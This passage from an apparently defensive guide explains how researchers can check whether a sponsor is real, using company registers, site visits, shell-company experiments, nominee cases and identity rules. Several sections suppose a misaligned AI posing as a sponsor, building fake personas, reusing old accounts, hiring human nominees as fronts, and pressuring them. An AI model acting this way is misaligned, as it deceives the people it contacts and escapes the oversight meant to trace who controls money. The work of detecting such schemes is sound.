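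A long list of publications doesn't prove that a sponsor is real. Futurism's *It's Called Marketing* reports an investigation by Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, into four finance writers who had more than 1,000 articles between them and appear to be invented. Their portraits were either stock photographs or probably AI-generated. A search for any of them would have returned plenty of financial articles but no clear history outside that work. Real people also tend to leave traces that nobody created to promote them, such as a name in the acknowledgements of someone else's thesis.

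### Borrowed histories and false dates

A genuine old trace can belong to somebody else. In 2016, technology and finance executives began receiving emails about senior jobs from managing directors of an investment firm called Sienna Ventures. For *The Ghost in the VC Machine*, Primack (2016) spoke or corresponded with about two dozen of these executives. Those who showed interest heard from a recruiter, who asked for a résumé and a digital signature. Many of those he spoke to also paid $99 to $129 to have the résumé converted to a special format before the job disappeared.

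A candidate who searched for Sienna Ventures would have found a working website, LinkedIn profiles and a press release about a new $100 million fund. A real Sienna Ventures, whose partners included a former chief executive of Apple, had wound down after the dot-com bust, but it had nothing to do with the people sending the emails. The new firm had bought its press releases. The recruiters based their advice on résumé formats partly on a blog post by a freelance writer, who told Primack that she had earned $10 for it and that someone had since changed its date.

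Primack learned more by asking the employers. Two of the recruiters claimed to have worked for Heidrick & Struggles, an executive search firm, which had no record of either. The investment firm 3i denied having employed a third, whose portrait was really that of an Italian philosophy professor. One of the managing directors shared his name with a television producer in Los Angeles, who said he had no connection with the firm. Some candidates had become suspicious earlier and investigated, but they "kept running into dead ends". Several dead ends together are also evidence of deception, since a real recruiter should have at least one former employer who remembers them.

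### What an AI could and could not supply

People made the Sienna front by hand, well before language models could write a convincing press release. An AI could now write the profiles, articles and references for dozens of such fronts in a day, with a new face for each. It could also avoid many of the slips in the Tenet case. It has no home time zone to forget about, it can check a surname before sending an email, and it could answer a request for a profile within a minute. So emails without mistakes are little evidence that a sponsor is genuine.

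Records that other organisations made years ago are much harder for an AI to supply. A charity holds its own payroll from 2015, and a university holds its enrolment records. To insert a false entry, an AI would have to break into the organisation's systems or persuade an employee to help, and either attempt could expose it. AI agents have attacked real organisations, so a break-in is possible. Even if it succeeded, the researcher could ask one of the officer's supposed colleagues, who would not remember her.

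An AI could build up a history over several years. A persona that starts publishing today will have four years of dated articles by 2030, and software can maintain many personas at once. The AI might also take over old accounts, as agents in the AISI tests used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. Both methods defeat a check that looks only at the age of an online profile. Neither puts the officer on the charity's payroll in 2015, so the researcher should check the dates of the important career claims rather than the age of the account.

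A hired front with a real career is more likely to pass this check than one with a forged history. If the foundation's officer really spent eight years at the charity, the researcher will be able to confirm it with her colleagues and the payroll records, but will still have to find out who controls the foundation.

Some genuine sponsors will also look suspicious under this check. A programme officer may be young, have changed her name, or have worked mostly in a language the search engine covers poorly. Some donors avoid publicity on principle. When a search finds nothing, the researcher can ask the officer for one fact that an outsider could confirm, such as a former employer to call or a grant in a university's records. Most people with a real work history can provide one quickly. If the officer instead sends another of the foundation's own documents, as Grigoriann's representative did,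 the researcher should wait until someone outside the foundation has confirmed part of the story.

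## Looking up the company and visiting its address

Former colleagues can vouch for the programme officer but not for the foundation. To find out whether the foundation exists, the researcher can search a company register, a government's list of the companies formed under its laws. Many registers are free to search online. If the foundation's website describes it as a British company with an office in London, its entry would be at Companies House, the UK registrar, and she could find it in a few minutes.

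### What a register records

An entry at Companies House gives a company's legal name and number, the date it was formed, its directors and its registered office, which is the address for official letters. It also names the "people with significant control", broadly those who hold more than a quarter of the shares or votes or who control the company in some other way. They are the closest thing on the register to beneficial owners. The entry also has a filing history, a dated list of the documents the company has sent in. These are mostly accounts and confirmation statements, which are yearly declarations that the company's details are up to date.

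The company supplies nearly all of this information itself. *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman on an experiment with firms that sell companies, describes registers around the world as mostly passive archives. At the time, the researchers knew of only one register, Jersey's, that held information on beneficial owners.

Companies House can now query and reject what companies send, according to its *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025). *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, a government announcement, reports that 151,000 company addresses have been removed since March 2024 to protect people from "identity hijacking". An address on the register may therefore belong to somebody who has never heard of the company.

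If the foundation has no entry, that is strong evidence against it, provided the researcher has searched the right register for the right name. An organisation's public name may differ from its legal one, and some charities are trusts, which don't appear on the company register. She should ask the officer for the foundation's legal name, its registration number and the country that issued it. British companies have to show these details on their letters and websites, so a genuine officer can easily provide them.

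A recent company registration matters only if it contradicts the sponsor's story. For example, a company formed in March can't have paid for ten years of water research. An old registration doesn't prove that the sponsor has a long history, because people can buy a company that somebody else formed years earlier.

A dormant company is one with no significant transactions during its financial year. Many owners keep one for harmless reasons, such as reserving a name. But if the foundation filed dormant accounts for a year in which it says it gave out grants, the money must have come from somewhere else, and the researcher should ask where.

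### Looking up the foundation

The researcher should start by looking up the registration number and comparing the register entry with what the officer has told her. A false sponsor can quote the number of a real company it has no connection to. If the name matches but the registered office or the directors don't, she can write to the company at the address on the register and ask whether it employs the officer.

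The filing history may show a change of name, directors and address within a few weeks. This suggests that the company has passed to new people, in which case its age is not evidence about them. The accounts show roughly how much the company owns. Small companies can file very brief accounts, but even a bare balance sheet showing assets of £100 would be hard to reconcile with a claim to give away millions each year.

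The register also lists the other companies a director serves. Several related ones are normal, while dozens in unrelated trades suggest that the director only signs papers. In December 2009, Thai special forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok that was carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. Findley and colleagues describe the case in their 2014 book, also called *Global Shell Games*. The company that had hired the plane had one director, Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old in New Zealand who had worked as a cook at a Burger King. A firm that set up companies for others paid her $15 for each document she signed, and she directed scores of other companies. Anyone who looked up her other posts could have guessed that she wasn't running all those companies, but couldn't have learned who was. The people behind the shipment were still unknown when the book came out.

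The researcher should also search for the address by itself. The book describes a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that was the official address of 2,000 companies, each with a mailbox in the main room. Sharing an address isn't suspicious in itself, since many honest firms use their accountant's, but a shared address is no evidence of an office or staff.

If the foundation claims to have an office, the researcher might ask a colleague who lives in London to visit it during working hours. The colleague should go without an appointment, which would give a false sponsor time to borrow a room. A nameplate and a rented desk prove little, so the colleague should also speak to people the foundation doesn't employ, such as the building's receptionist, the caretaker or the neighbours. If the caretaker has never heard of the foundation, that is good evidence that it doesn't work there.

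### Two companies that nobody could find

In the winter of 2018–19, false sponsors made offers to two staff members of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying. The group had reported in October 2018 that spyware made by NSO Group, an Israeli company, had infected the phone of a friend of Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist murdered that month. The fullest account of what followed is the Associated Press's *Spy vs. spy*, written by reporters who took part in the investigation.

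On 6 December, a man calling himself Gary Bowman messaged Bahr Abdul Razzak, a Syrian refugee and Citizen Lab researcher, on LinkedIn. Bowman described himself as a South African financial technology executive living in Madrid. He said Abdul Razzak's technical background and work with Syrian refugees would suit a new initiative at his company, FlameTech. Abdul Razzak found the proposal a bit odd but met him on 18 December at a luxury hotel in Toronto. Instead of discussing refugees, Bowman asked whether he earned enough, whether he prayed, and why he wrote only about NSO. He seemed to be reading the questions from cue cards.

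Abdul Razzak came away shaken and told his colleagues, who looked into FlameTech. They found a LinkedIn page, a few social media profiles and an entry on Crunchbase, a website that lists businesses. A reverse image search showed that the photograph of its chief executive, "Mauricio Alonso", was a stock picture.

The Associated Press found no match for FlameTech in Orbis, a commercial database covering some 300 million companies, or in Madrid's official register. Orbis had no record of Alonso either. FlameTech claimed to have 250 square metres of office space in a Madrid skyscraper, but a reporter who went there found no trace of it, and nobody answered the company's telephone.

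The news agency was about to publish when a second man wrote to Citizen Lab. On 9 January 2019, "Michel Lambert" emailed John Scott-Railton, who had helped look into FlameTech. Lambert said he was a director of CPW-Consulting, an agricultural technology firm in Paris. He praised Scott-Railton's early doctoral research on taking aerial photographs from kites and said some of his clients could use the method. The programme officer mentions the researcher's paper for the same purpose, and anyone who can find a publication list can do that.

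Whoever invented CPW-Consulting had prepared for a web search. The firm had advertised for a digital mapping specialist, and a blog post called it a major player in Africa. But Scott-Railton found that the advertisement copied another company's almost word for word, and the blogger seemed to have written nothing else. Neither Orbis nor Infogreffe, the French commercial court register, listed the firm. The Associated Press found a mainly residential building at its supposed office, where neither the residents nor the caretaker had heard of it.

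By 19 January, when Lambert proposed a meeting in New York, Scott-Railton was certain it was a trap. He accepted so that he could set one of his own. At lunch on 24 January he carried hidden recorders, and two Associated Press journalists sat a few tables away. Lambert talked about kites for a while before turning to Citizen Lab and NSO. Scott-Railton saw what looked like a camera lens in a large pen Lambert had put on the table. After dessert the journalists came over and asked Lambert why his company didn't seem to exist. He answered, "I don't have to give you any explanation," and retreated to a back room.

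The checks exposed both companies but did not identify the people behind them. In its statement the next day, Citizen Lab (2019) said it had no evidence that NSO was responsible, and NSO denied any involvement.

Abdul Razzak had 12 days between the first message and the breakfast, which was ample time to search the Madrid register. A search might have spared him hours of questioning and what he believes was a secret recording. Scott-Railton already knew about a colleague's bad experience, so his caution doesn't show that people usually check in time.

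The register searches and the visits were better evidence than anything on the web. A young company may well have a thin website, and it might use a stock photograph out of laziness. It's much harder to explain why a company with a large office in Madrid would be missing from both the city's register and the building.

### How easily a false sponsor could register

The people behind FlameTech and CPW-Consulting paid for international flights and luxury hotels but apparently never formed a company in either name. They could probably have done so cheaply. In *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, Sharman (2010) tested how hard it was to form a company without proof of identity. In 2007 and 2008 he emailed 54 corporate service providers (firms that form companies for clients and handle the paperwork) in 22 countries. He presented himself as an international consultant who wanted confidentiality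 and low taxes.

Of the 45 providers that gave usable replies, 17 offered to form a company without independent proof of the customer's identity. They wanted only a credit card and a delivery address, and charged between $800 and $3,000, with a slightly smaller fee each year after that. In the United States and other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 13 of 17 providers made such an offer, compared with 4 of 28 in the offshore centres often called tax havens. A bank account for the company was much harder to get anonymously.

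Sharman also set up some companies. For one of them, André Pascal Enterprises, a British provider filed the application with Companies House electronically, and Sharman signed the documents without showing identification. Anyone who then looked up the company would have found a valid entry.

With Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, he repeated the test on a larger scale for *Global Shell Games*. The team invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. International standards against money laundering require that the authorities be able to find a company's real owner. The team counted a reply as compliant only if the provider asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government-issued photo identity document. Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification,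 and 22% asked for none.

The team randomly assigned each provider one version of the email. In the standard version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third version described a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which the team intended as an obvious warning of terrorist financing. In another, the standard customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table gives results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. Its percentages are calculated from the team's published counts.

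| Customer in the email | Emails sent | Providers that replied | Asked for no identification (of replies) | Asked for certified identification (of replies) | Refused (of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,118 | 55% | 16% | 34% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 46% | 19% | 33% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 42% | 13% | 37% | 24% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 50% | 12% | 28% | 25% |

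Providers who replied to the customer with the corruption risk treated him almost exactly like the standard customer. Findley and colleagues found it especially worrying that the share of all emails that led to a request for certified identification fell from 19% to 15%. But most of that drop came from providers who didn't reply, and some of them may have been avoiding a customer they distrusted. The terrorism profile made providers more careful, but about one in eight of those who replied to it was still willing to form a company without seeing any document.

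With the offer to pay extra, fewer of the providers who replied asked for certified documents, but more of them refused. The report's summary describes the demand for certified identification as falling "precipitously", which is too strong for a drop from 19% to 14% of all emails.

Many providers never replied, which could have been a polite refusal, so the team sent them a harmless message from another invented customer, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of them had probably not been screening anyone. If silence counts as a failure to get a company, a customer outside the United States had to approach about 12 providers on average to receive one offer without identity checks, which is easy for software that can send emails all day.

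Tax havens again did better than rich countries. The average customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to get such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in developed ones. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made one. American firms that specialised in forming companies were easier to buy from than providers in any country except Kenya. In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers asked for notarised documents.

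In a blog post also titled *Global Shell Games*, Sharman reports that a country's official score for following the international standard had almost no relation to what its providers did. In a smaller test in 2012, an American radio journalist ordered one company in Belize and another in Delaware, and only the Belize firm followed the identification rule, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016). The researcher should therefore not be less careful because a sponsor's company is in London or Delaware, or assume the worst because it is in the Cayman Islands.

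These experiments measured what providers offered by email more than a decade ago. The large one stopped before any purchase, and some providers might have asked for documents once they received an order. Laws have changed since then, and providers' habits may have too. The results are especially relevant to an AI sponsor because the customers in the large experiment existed only as email accounts. An AI writing the same messages would presumably have received the same offers, though it would still have needed a way to pay and somebody's signature.

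Findley and colleagues point out that most shell companies serve legal purposes, such as holding shares in other companies, so the foundation isn't necessarily dishonest if it turns out to be one. In that case, the researcher should ask who does its work and where its money comes from.

### What the rules require in late 2026

An AI working alone would now find it harder to register a company in Britain, because new directors and people with significant control have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. Nobody can form a company without verified directors, according to Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House*. Companies House says most people can verify online in minutes with a passport or driving licence, or by answering security questions. They then receive a personal code, which they must use for every company role they hold. They can also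 verify through an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

Existing directors had a year to comply. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports the official figures for 11 November 2026, a week before that year ended. By then, 88.1% of companies had met the requirement and 12.18 million appointments had been verified, nearly 83% of those on the register. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* notes that an appointment is a role, not a person. Somebody with five directorships therefore counts five times.

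ABC Money reports that Companies House stopped more than 2,700 suspicious attempts to form a company. No figure exists for the attempts it missed. Companies House plans to add a public note to entries where somebody has missed the legal deadline for verifying their identity. Until then, the researcher can look up a director's verification deadline on the register.

The penalties so far have been small. On 16 September 2026, a London court convicted three directors in the first prosecutions under the new rules. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* lists fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs. Such fines would hardly deter an intelligence service. They may not matter much to the researcher either, because a false sponsor who needs a new company has to get past the identity check before it could face a fine.

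The rules still leave gaps. When they came in, they did not cover limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, or the officers of a company that controls another. People who file documents on a company's behalf will not have to verify their identity before November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*. If another company owns the foundation, the researcher may find a verified director in London but no one verified higher up the ownership chain.

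To get a British company, an AI would have to either pass the identity check with a false document, which the models in RepliBench failed to do, or hire someone with a genuine passport as a front. That person could serve as a nominee director, who acts on someone else's instructions.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. An interim rule in March 2025 narrowed that duty to foreign companies registered to do business in the country. A final rule made the exemption for American companies permanent on 14 August 2026, as Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans already reported,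 according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The researcher loses less from this than the police do, because FinCEN's database was never open to the public. Americans form companies under state law, and state registers generally don't record who owns them. If the foundation were a Delaware company, she could confirm that it exists but would have to ask its officers who owns it, and investigators would no longer have a federal list to check their answer against.

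An EU regulation due to apply from July 2027 will set common rules across member states on who counts as a beneficial owner and what companies must report. The owners' names won't be open to everyone, because the EU's highest court struck down general public access in 2022. A separate directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Someone about to do business with a company may also qualify, but would have to apply and explain why. Basic company entries remain public, so anyone can search the French register for a firm like CPW-Consulting before agreeing to meet for lunch.

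## Finding the person behind the nominee

Suppose the researcher finds the foundation at Companies House. The entry shows one director, a woman in Leeds who has verified her identity and owns all the shares. This doesn't establish that she controls the foundation, because the entry would look the same if she had never made a decision about it and signed whatever somebody else sent her.

### How control moves away from the register

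A nominee shareholder, like a nominee director, acts on someone else's instructions, voting as told and passing on any dividends. A straw owner is registered as owning a company or asset that someone else controls, often as a favour to a relative or friend. *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, describes a company that won a software contract from a Russian state agency without the expertise to do the work. Its owners on paper drew a salary from it, and the brother of an official at the agency controlled them.

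A nominee's signature is legally as good as any other director's, so the hidden principal needs a way to keep control. A power of attorney, which authorises one person to act for another, can give practical control of the company back to the principal. Some nominees also sign an undated letter of resignation in advance. The public register rarely shows either document, according to *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank study of nominees by Nielson and Sharman (2022). The study cites a Canadian woman who received $100 for each of 200 directorships and testified that she had done nothing except sign papers.

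A company can also own or direct another company. The foundation's shareholder might be a Cypriot company that belongs to one in the British Virgin Islands, and each country's register covers only its own part of the chain. Some chains form a circle, with company A belonging to B, B to C, and C to A. Nielson and Sharman argue that if the company, its nominees and its owner are in three different countries, the owner could be untraceable even if all three countries follow the international rules.

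Even the entry for the beneficial owner may name a nominee. In August 2020, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in Beirut's port and killed more than 200 people. Savaro Limited, a British company, had acted as go-between in the sale. The British register listed Marina Psyllou, who worked for a company-formation firm in Cyprus, as Savaro's owner. In January 2021 she told journalists that she was acting for someone else. She was an officer of at least 159 companies, so a search for her name would have raised doubts that the Savaro entry alone did not.

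### Disclosed and concealed nominees

Nielson and Sharman think most nominee arrangements are legal and harmless. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, for example, appoints nominee directors to look after its interests in companies it invests in. Some countries, including Singapore and Australia, require companies to have a director who lives there, so foreign owners often have to hire one. If the woman in Leeds names the donor in Geneva she represents, she is a disclosed nominee, and the researcher can check the donor next. A concealed nominee claims to be in charge, or admits to acting for someone but won't say whom.

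A lawful nominee may still know very little. In Singapore Police Force's *Resident dir sentenced to $4,000 fine* (2021), a local director helped set up a company and then gave a foreign client full control of it, including its bank account, which later received money from fraud. Courts generally hold nominees to all the usual duties of a director. Singapore has since imposed harsher sentences, including in the cases covered by The Star's *Jail, fine for S'porean director of 980 firms* (2023) and Singapore Police Force's *Former directors of corporate service provider jailed for Companies Act offences* (2025).

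The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, tightened its rules on nominees in March 2022. Countries now have three options. They can make nominees disclose their status and their principal's identity, with at least the status made public. They can license professional nominees and have them report the principal to the authorities, or ban nominees. Under the licensing option, the police might be able to look up the donor in Geneva, but the researcher could not. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), a campaign group's response to an FATF consultation, would allow nominee directors only in very specific circumstances, such as when a large investor has the right to appoint one.

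### What the World Bank study found

Nielson and Sharman used the method of *Global Shell Games* on a larger scale to find out how readily firms that form companies would offer a nominee. Between 2019 and 2021, their team sent 20,079 email enquiries about companies and corporate bank accounts, without mentioning nominees. The team then searched the replies for terms such as "nominee director" and "resident shareholder". The proportions in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

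| Provider's reply | Replies | Replies that mentioned a nominee or local stand-in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, and asked for photo identification or a visit | 1,919 | 287 | 15% |
| Willing, but asked for neither | 1,454 | 111 | 8% |
| Refused | 2,871 | 75 | 3% |

The study's headline figure is that 14% of the providers willing to do business offered a nominee unprompted, but this includes 75 mentions by providers who refused business. Without them, the share is 12%. Mentioning a nominee also isn't always an offer to hide someone. Singapore and Australia had the highest rates, at 72% and 71%, and providers there may have been explaining the rule about local directors.

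Providers who asked for identification were about twice as likely to mention nominees as those who didn't. Many were apparently willing to keep a customer's name off the public record while holding a copy of the customer's passport. The police might be able to get that copy with a court order, but the researcher can't, so she may see the same register entry whether or not the provider checked the customer's identity.

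As in the earlier experiment, some customers wanted secrecy or seemed to pose a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. The team also gave some customers names close to those on an American sanctions list. None of this clearly changed how often providers mentioned nominees. Providers mentioned them in reply to 1.8% of emails from customers who demanded secrecy, compared with 2.0% of emails from those who did not. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, but providers seem to have offered nominees as a standard item to almost anyone.

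Countries with registers of beneficial owners received 42% of the emails but accounted for 56% of the mentions. Perhaps the registers gave owners a new reason to want a stand-in, or perhaps countries with many nominees were quicker to set up registers. Nielson and Sharman say they can't tell from their data.

Some of the offers were frank. One provider described its service as "basically renting another person's name". Another proposed a "nominee beneficial owner", who would be presented to the bank as the real one. Nielson and Sharman call the phrase a contradiction in terms, since a person is either the real owner or a stand-in. A bank that accepted such a person would have a complete file on the stand-in rather than the real owner.

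Their main remedy is for governments to penalise directors who neglect their duties, supervise the firms that supply nominees, and look at chains of companies across borders instead of one country at a time. Their best example is New Zealand, where the company behind the North Korean arms flight had its nominee director. A 2014 reform required every company to have a director living in the country, with a limited exception for Australian residents. The government also set up a 17-member enforcement team. When the researchers formed a company there in 2018, local providers were unwilling to act as nominees because they would be liable for what the company did.

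Nielson and Sharman believe criminals now use New Zealand companies much less, but give no figures. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, finds a similar gap in work on financial secrecy and national security, where nobody has tracked over time whether more transparency leads to better results.

### What investigators found in 106 cases

FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) examines how people hide their ownership in practice, which emails to providers do not show. It draws on 106 cases submitted by national authorities. The Egmont Group is a network of the government units that analyse reports of suspicious payments. Nominees, and informal straw owners in particular, appeared in a large majority of the cases. Most cases also involved a professional such as a lawyer, an accountant or a company-formation firm. Investigators judged about half of these professionals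 to be complicit, and only four had reported anything suspicious.

The authorities had discovered these cases and chose to submit them, so the cases can't show how common nominees are in concealment that nobody discovers. They do suggest that an investigator should look for evidence of the owner's direct control, such as authority to sign for a bank account, because in most of them the owner kept some direct control as well as working through other people. But the researcher would need the bank or the nominee to tell her about it.

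### The pensioner with thousands of companies

A nominee who serves many companies is easier to detect. On paper, Erik Vanagels of Riga was one of the world's richest men. The Sunday Times' *Boozy Latvian ‘billionaire’ is smokescreen for fraud* (2013) reports that his name had concealed the true beneficiaries of thousands of firms. Companies under his name and that of another Latvian, Stan Gorin, stood behind the owner of the Faina, a ship that was carrying 33 tanks when Somali pirates captured it in 2008.

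Reporters for Re:Baltica's *A Farm of Directors* went looking for Ēriks Vanagels. The British register listed two men by that name at the same Riga address, with different dates of birth. The reporters could not find the younger one and thought he probably didn't exist. The other was 71, and his longtime girlfriend told them that he was a half-blind former lathe operator who had been out of work for years. When they asked whether he was a banker with millions, she laughed and pointed at her shabby wallpaper.

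Anyone offered a contract by one of his companies could have learned much of this beforehand. A search for his name would have turned up companies in unrelated trades, and the two dates of birth would have been another warning. A High Court judgment from July 2010, quoted in *Fraud trail leads to OAP’s tiny flat*, also described Vanagels as the "nominee shareholder and director" of a company in the British Virgin Islands.

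A call would have been less useful. When the reporters rang a Skype account in Vanagels's name, a man answered in English and asked them to try again later, but this didn't establish who he was.

None of these checks would have revealed the owners. *Behind the Proxies*, an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, got closer by finding papers that replaced one Latvian nominee with another at 18 New Zealand companies. The papers carried the fax header of a Riga bank, which was evidence of where the instructions had come from but did not identify the bank's customers.

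A search for the number of directorships can also point to an innocent person. A Riga bank employee shared his name and date of birth with the director of more than 400 British companies. He told Re:Baltica that somebody had misused his data and forged his signature, and his bank confirmed that the passport details on file for one company were wrong. The researcher should therefore contact a suspected nominee through an independent address before drawing conclusions. The count also helps only with nominees who serve many companies. ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* identified 28 people who together had represented more than 21,000 companies, but a count would miss a new nominee whom a sponsor recruits for a single company.

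### The real director in Budapest

The director of B.A.C. Consulting had one company and a real career. In September 2024, pagers used by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. They carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm, which said it had only licensed its name and that B.A.C. had made them. Reuters' *Who is Cristiana Barsony-Arcidiacono?* (2024) identifies B.A.C.'s chief executive and owner as a 49-year-old Italian-Hungarian. She said she had not made the pagers and was only an intermediary.

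The company would have passed a basic check. According to The Times of Israel's *Hungary: Exploding pagers weren't made here* (2024), it had been registered in Hungary since May 2022 and reported revenue of $725,000 in its first year and $593,000 in its second. Its manager was a real person, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could confirm part of her past.

A closer look would have raised questions about the business. ABC News' *A Hungarian company is linked to the pagers that exploded in Lebanon* reports that she described herself as a strategic adviser to the atomic agency, which confirmed only a nine-month internship in 2008 and 2009. The company's website listed its fields as the environment, development and international affairs. A buyer who asked to see the factory would have learned that B.A.C. had none in Hungary. The government said the company was a trading intermediary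 and that the pagers had never been in the country.

The dates also conflicted. Gold Apollo's head said the licence was three years old, but Telex's *Here's what we know so far about the Hungarian company linked to the exploded pagers* (2024) notes that B.A.C. had been in business for only two years. He may have misremembered, but the discrepancy would have been worth asking about before signing anything.

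These checks would have shown that B.A.C. was not the manufacturer, but not whom it served. Telex's *Pager blasts Mossad companies in Budapest and Sofia appear to be shell companies* (2024) links the company to Israel's foreign intelligence service and adds that people who head such companies often don't know who their clients are. It is not established whether that was true of B.A.C.'s director. She later gave Hungarian investigators invoices, receipts and contracts from the deal, according to Telex's *Hungarian-Italian woman implicated in pager blasts turned contracts and invoices over to authorities* (2024). A buyer could have asked for the same papers in advance, since contracts name the other parties to a deal even when the register shows only one owner.

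### Companies without a human member

Vanagels and the director in Budapest at least gave investigators a human being to question. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that a company might not need one. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company whose founders can write most of its internal rules. A person would form an LLC, adopt an agreement that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides, and then leave. The company could still own property and sign contracts. Bayern (2016) calls the result a "memberless" entity. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), which he wrote with colleagues, gives the harmless example of an online storage service run entirely by algorithms.

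Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts the argument and is alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki worries that a company would give software an identity it could use to trade and commit crimes without anyone noticing that it wasn't human. LoPucki argues that governments could not stop this, because they generally don't know who controls the companies they register. A company could also move to another jurisdiction if one state changed its law, and states that earn fees from registering companies have little reason to be strict.

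In *Algorithmic entities*, a shorter article for the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, LoPucki claims legal scholars agree that anyone can legally put an algorithm in control of a company. That seems overstated, since Bayern (2019) acknowledges resistance to the idea in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* Some critics expect courts to find his reading of the statutes too far from legal experience. Others think judges would block such companies out of fear of robots, or because the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects these objections, but he is predicting how courts would rule on an arrangement that is still largely theoretical.

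Bayern also replies, in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), that one cooperative human would be enough. That person could remain the company's only member, with a formal power to change its rules, and let the software run it. A court that insisted on a human member would rule out a company with no members but not this one. This reply matters more to someone checking a sponsor, because an AI would probably find it easier to use a willing or unwitting nominee than to test a disputed legal theory.

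### When the hidden principal is an AI

Ownership tracing assumes a human at the end of the chain. Under the FATF's rules, an investigator who finds a nominee in control must identify the natural person for whom the nominee is ultimately acting. If the nominee takes orders from a misaligned AI, there may be no such person. The investigator might record the owner as unknown, or name the AI's developer, who gave no orders and may not know that the company exists. The most likely mistake is to stop at the nominee, because she has a passport, her name is on the shares, and nobody else has a legal claim to them.

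An AI might also leave less paperwork than a human principal. A human who wants the company back from a nominee has a reason to keep a power of attorney or a side agreement, and investigators can find those. An AI has no legal standing to enforce either one, and it could run the company by sending instructions and holding the passwords. So if the woman in Leeds says she has signed no agreement with anyone, that is weaker evidence of her independence than it would be if only humans could be principals.

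The same lack of legal standing would make the AI's position less secure. Nielson and Sharman describe a trade-off between secrecy and control, because a nominee has real legal powers and may use them. After the former Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos died, some of the people holding his money in Switzerland apparently kept it from his family. A nominee who discovered that her principal was an AI could empty the account, and the AI could sue her only through another human. It could still threaten her or stop paying her. It could also spread its money across several nominees to limit its losses if one cheated it.

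If a company-formation firm asks for its customer's passport, the AI might have to find a second person to act as the customer. The chain might then contain several people who all give their real names, and the firm's file would lead the police to another hired front.

### Questions for a nominee

The documents may not name anyone behind the nominee, so the researcher should ask the nominee directly how the arrangement works. Several of the questions below are based on warning signs listed by FATF and the Egmont Group, such as directors with no active role, clients who avoid personal contact and unexplained powers of attorney.

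| Question | What the answer can show |
|---|---|
| Do you make the foundation's decisions, or does someone instruct you? | A disclosed nominee can say so and name the principal |
| Who gives the instructions, and may I speak to them? | A name gives the researcher someone new to check |
| How do the instructions reach you? | Messages from a single account are no evidence of a human sender |
| Have you met? Where, and who else was there? | A third person may be able to confirm the meeting |
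| Who pays you, and from whose account? | A payer with no clear link to the foundation needs explaining |
| Who else can sign for the foundation or use its bank account? | Control may lie with someone who is not on the register |
| Which instruction have you refused or changed? | A director with real authority can usually give an example |
| How many other companies do you direct? | The researcher can compare the answer with the register |

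The nominee may have a lawful reason not to answer, such as a lawyer's duty of confidentiality to a client. The researcher can respect that and still turn down the money, because she has learned nothing more about the sponsor. She can also ask the nominee to pass on a request that the sponsor identify himself to her directly.

A lying nominee can have a story ready, and an AI could write one for her in seconds. The questions about meetings and payments are more useful than the general ones because a hotel, a colleague or a bank statement might contradict a false answer. An honest nominee could be mistaken, since a sponsor can hire somebody to pose as the donor. If she says she has met the donor, the next question should be how she knew who that person was.

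If the woman in Leeds says she has only ever exchanged messages with the donor, she is in much the same position as the researcher. She also has more to lose, because the law may hold her responsible for what the foundation does. She has good reason to stop signing its papers until she knows who is sending the messages.

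## What bank checks and payments reveal

The woman in Leeds needs an account before she can pay the researcher. To open a bank account in the foundation's name, she has to pass the bank's know-your-customer checks. The researcher never sees the bank's file, so she can infer from a $2,000 payment only that some account holder passed some bank's check.

### How a bank opens the account

The bank first asks for proof that the foundation exists, such as a certificate of incorporation, and for the woman's passport or driving licence. Staff or software check the documents for signs of forgery and compare her details with other records.

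The face match then compares the photograph in the document with a selfie or short video. A match proves little if the same person made both pictures, so many banks add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a picture, recording or generated video. Together these steps test whether the applicant is a real person and who that person is. Someone hired to front for an AI passes them without faking anything.

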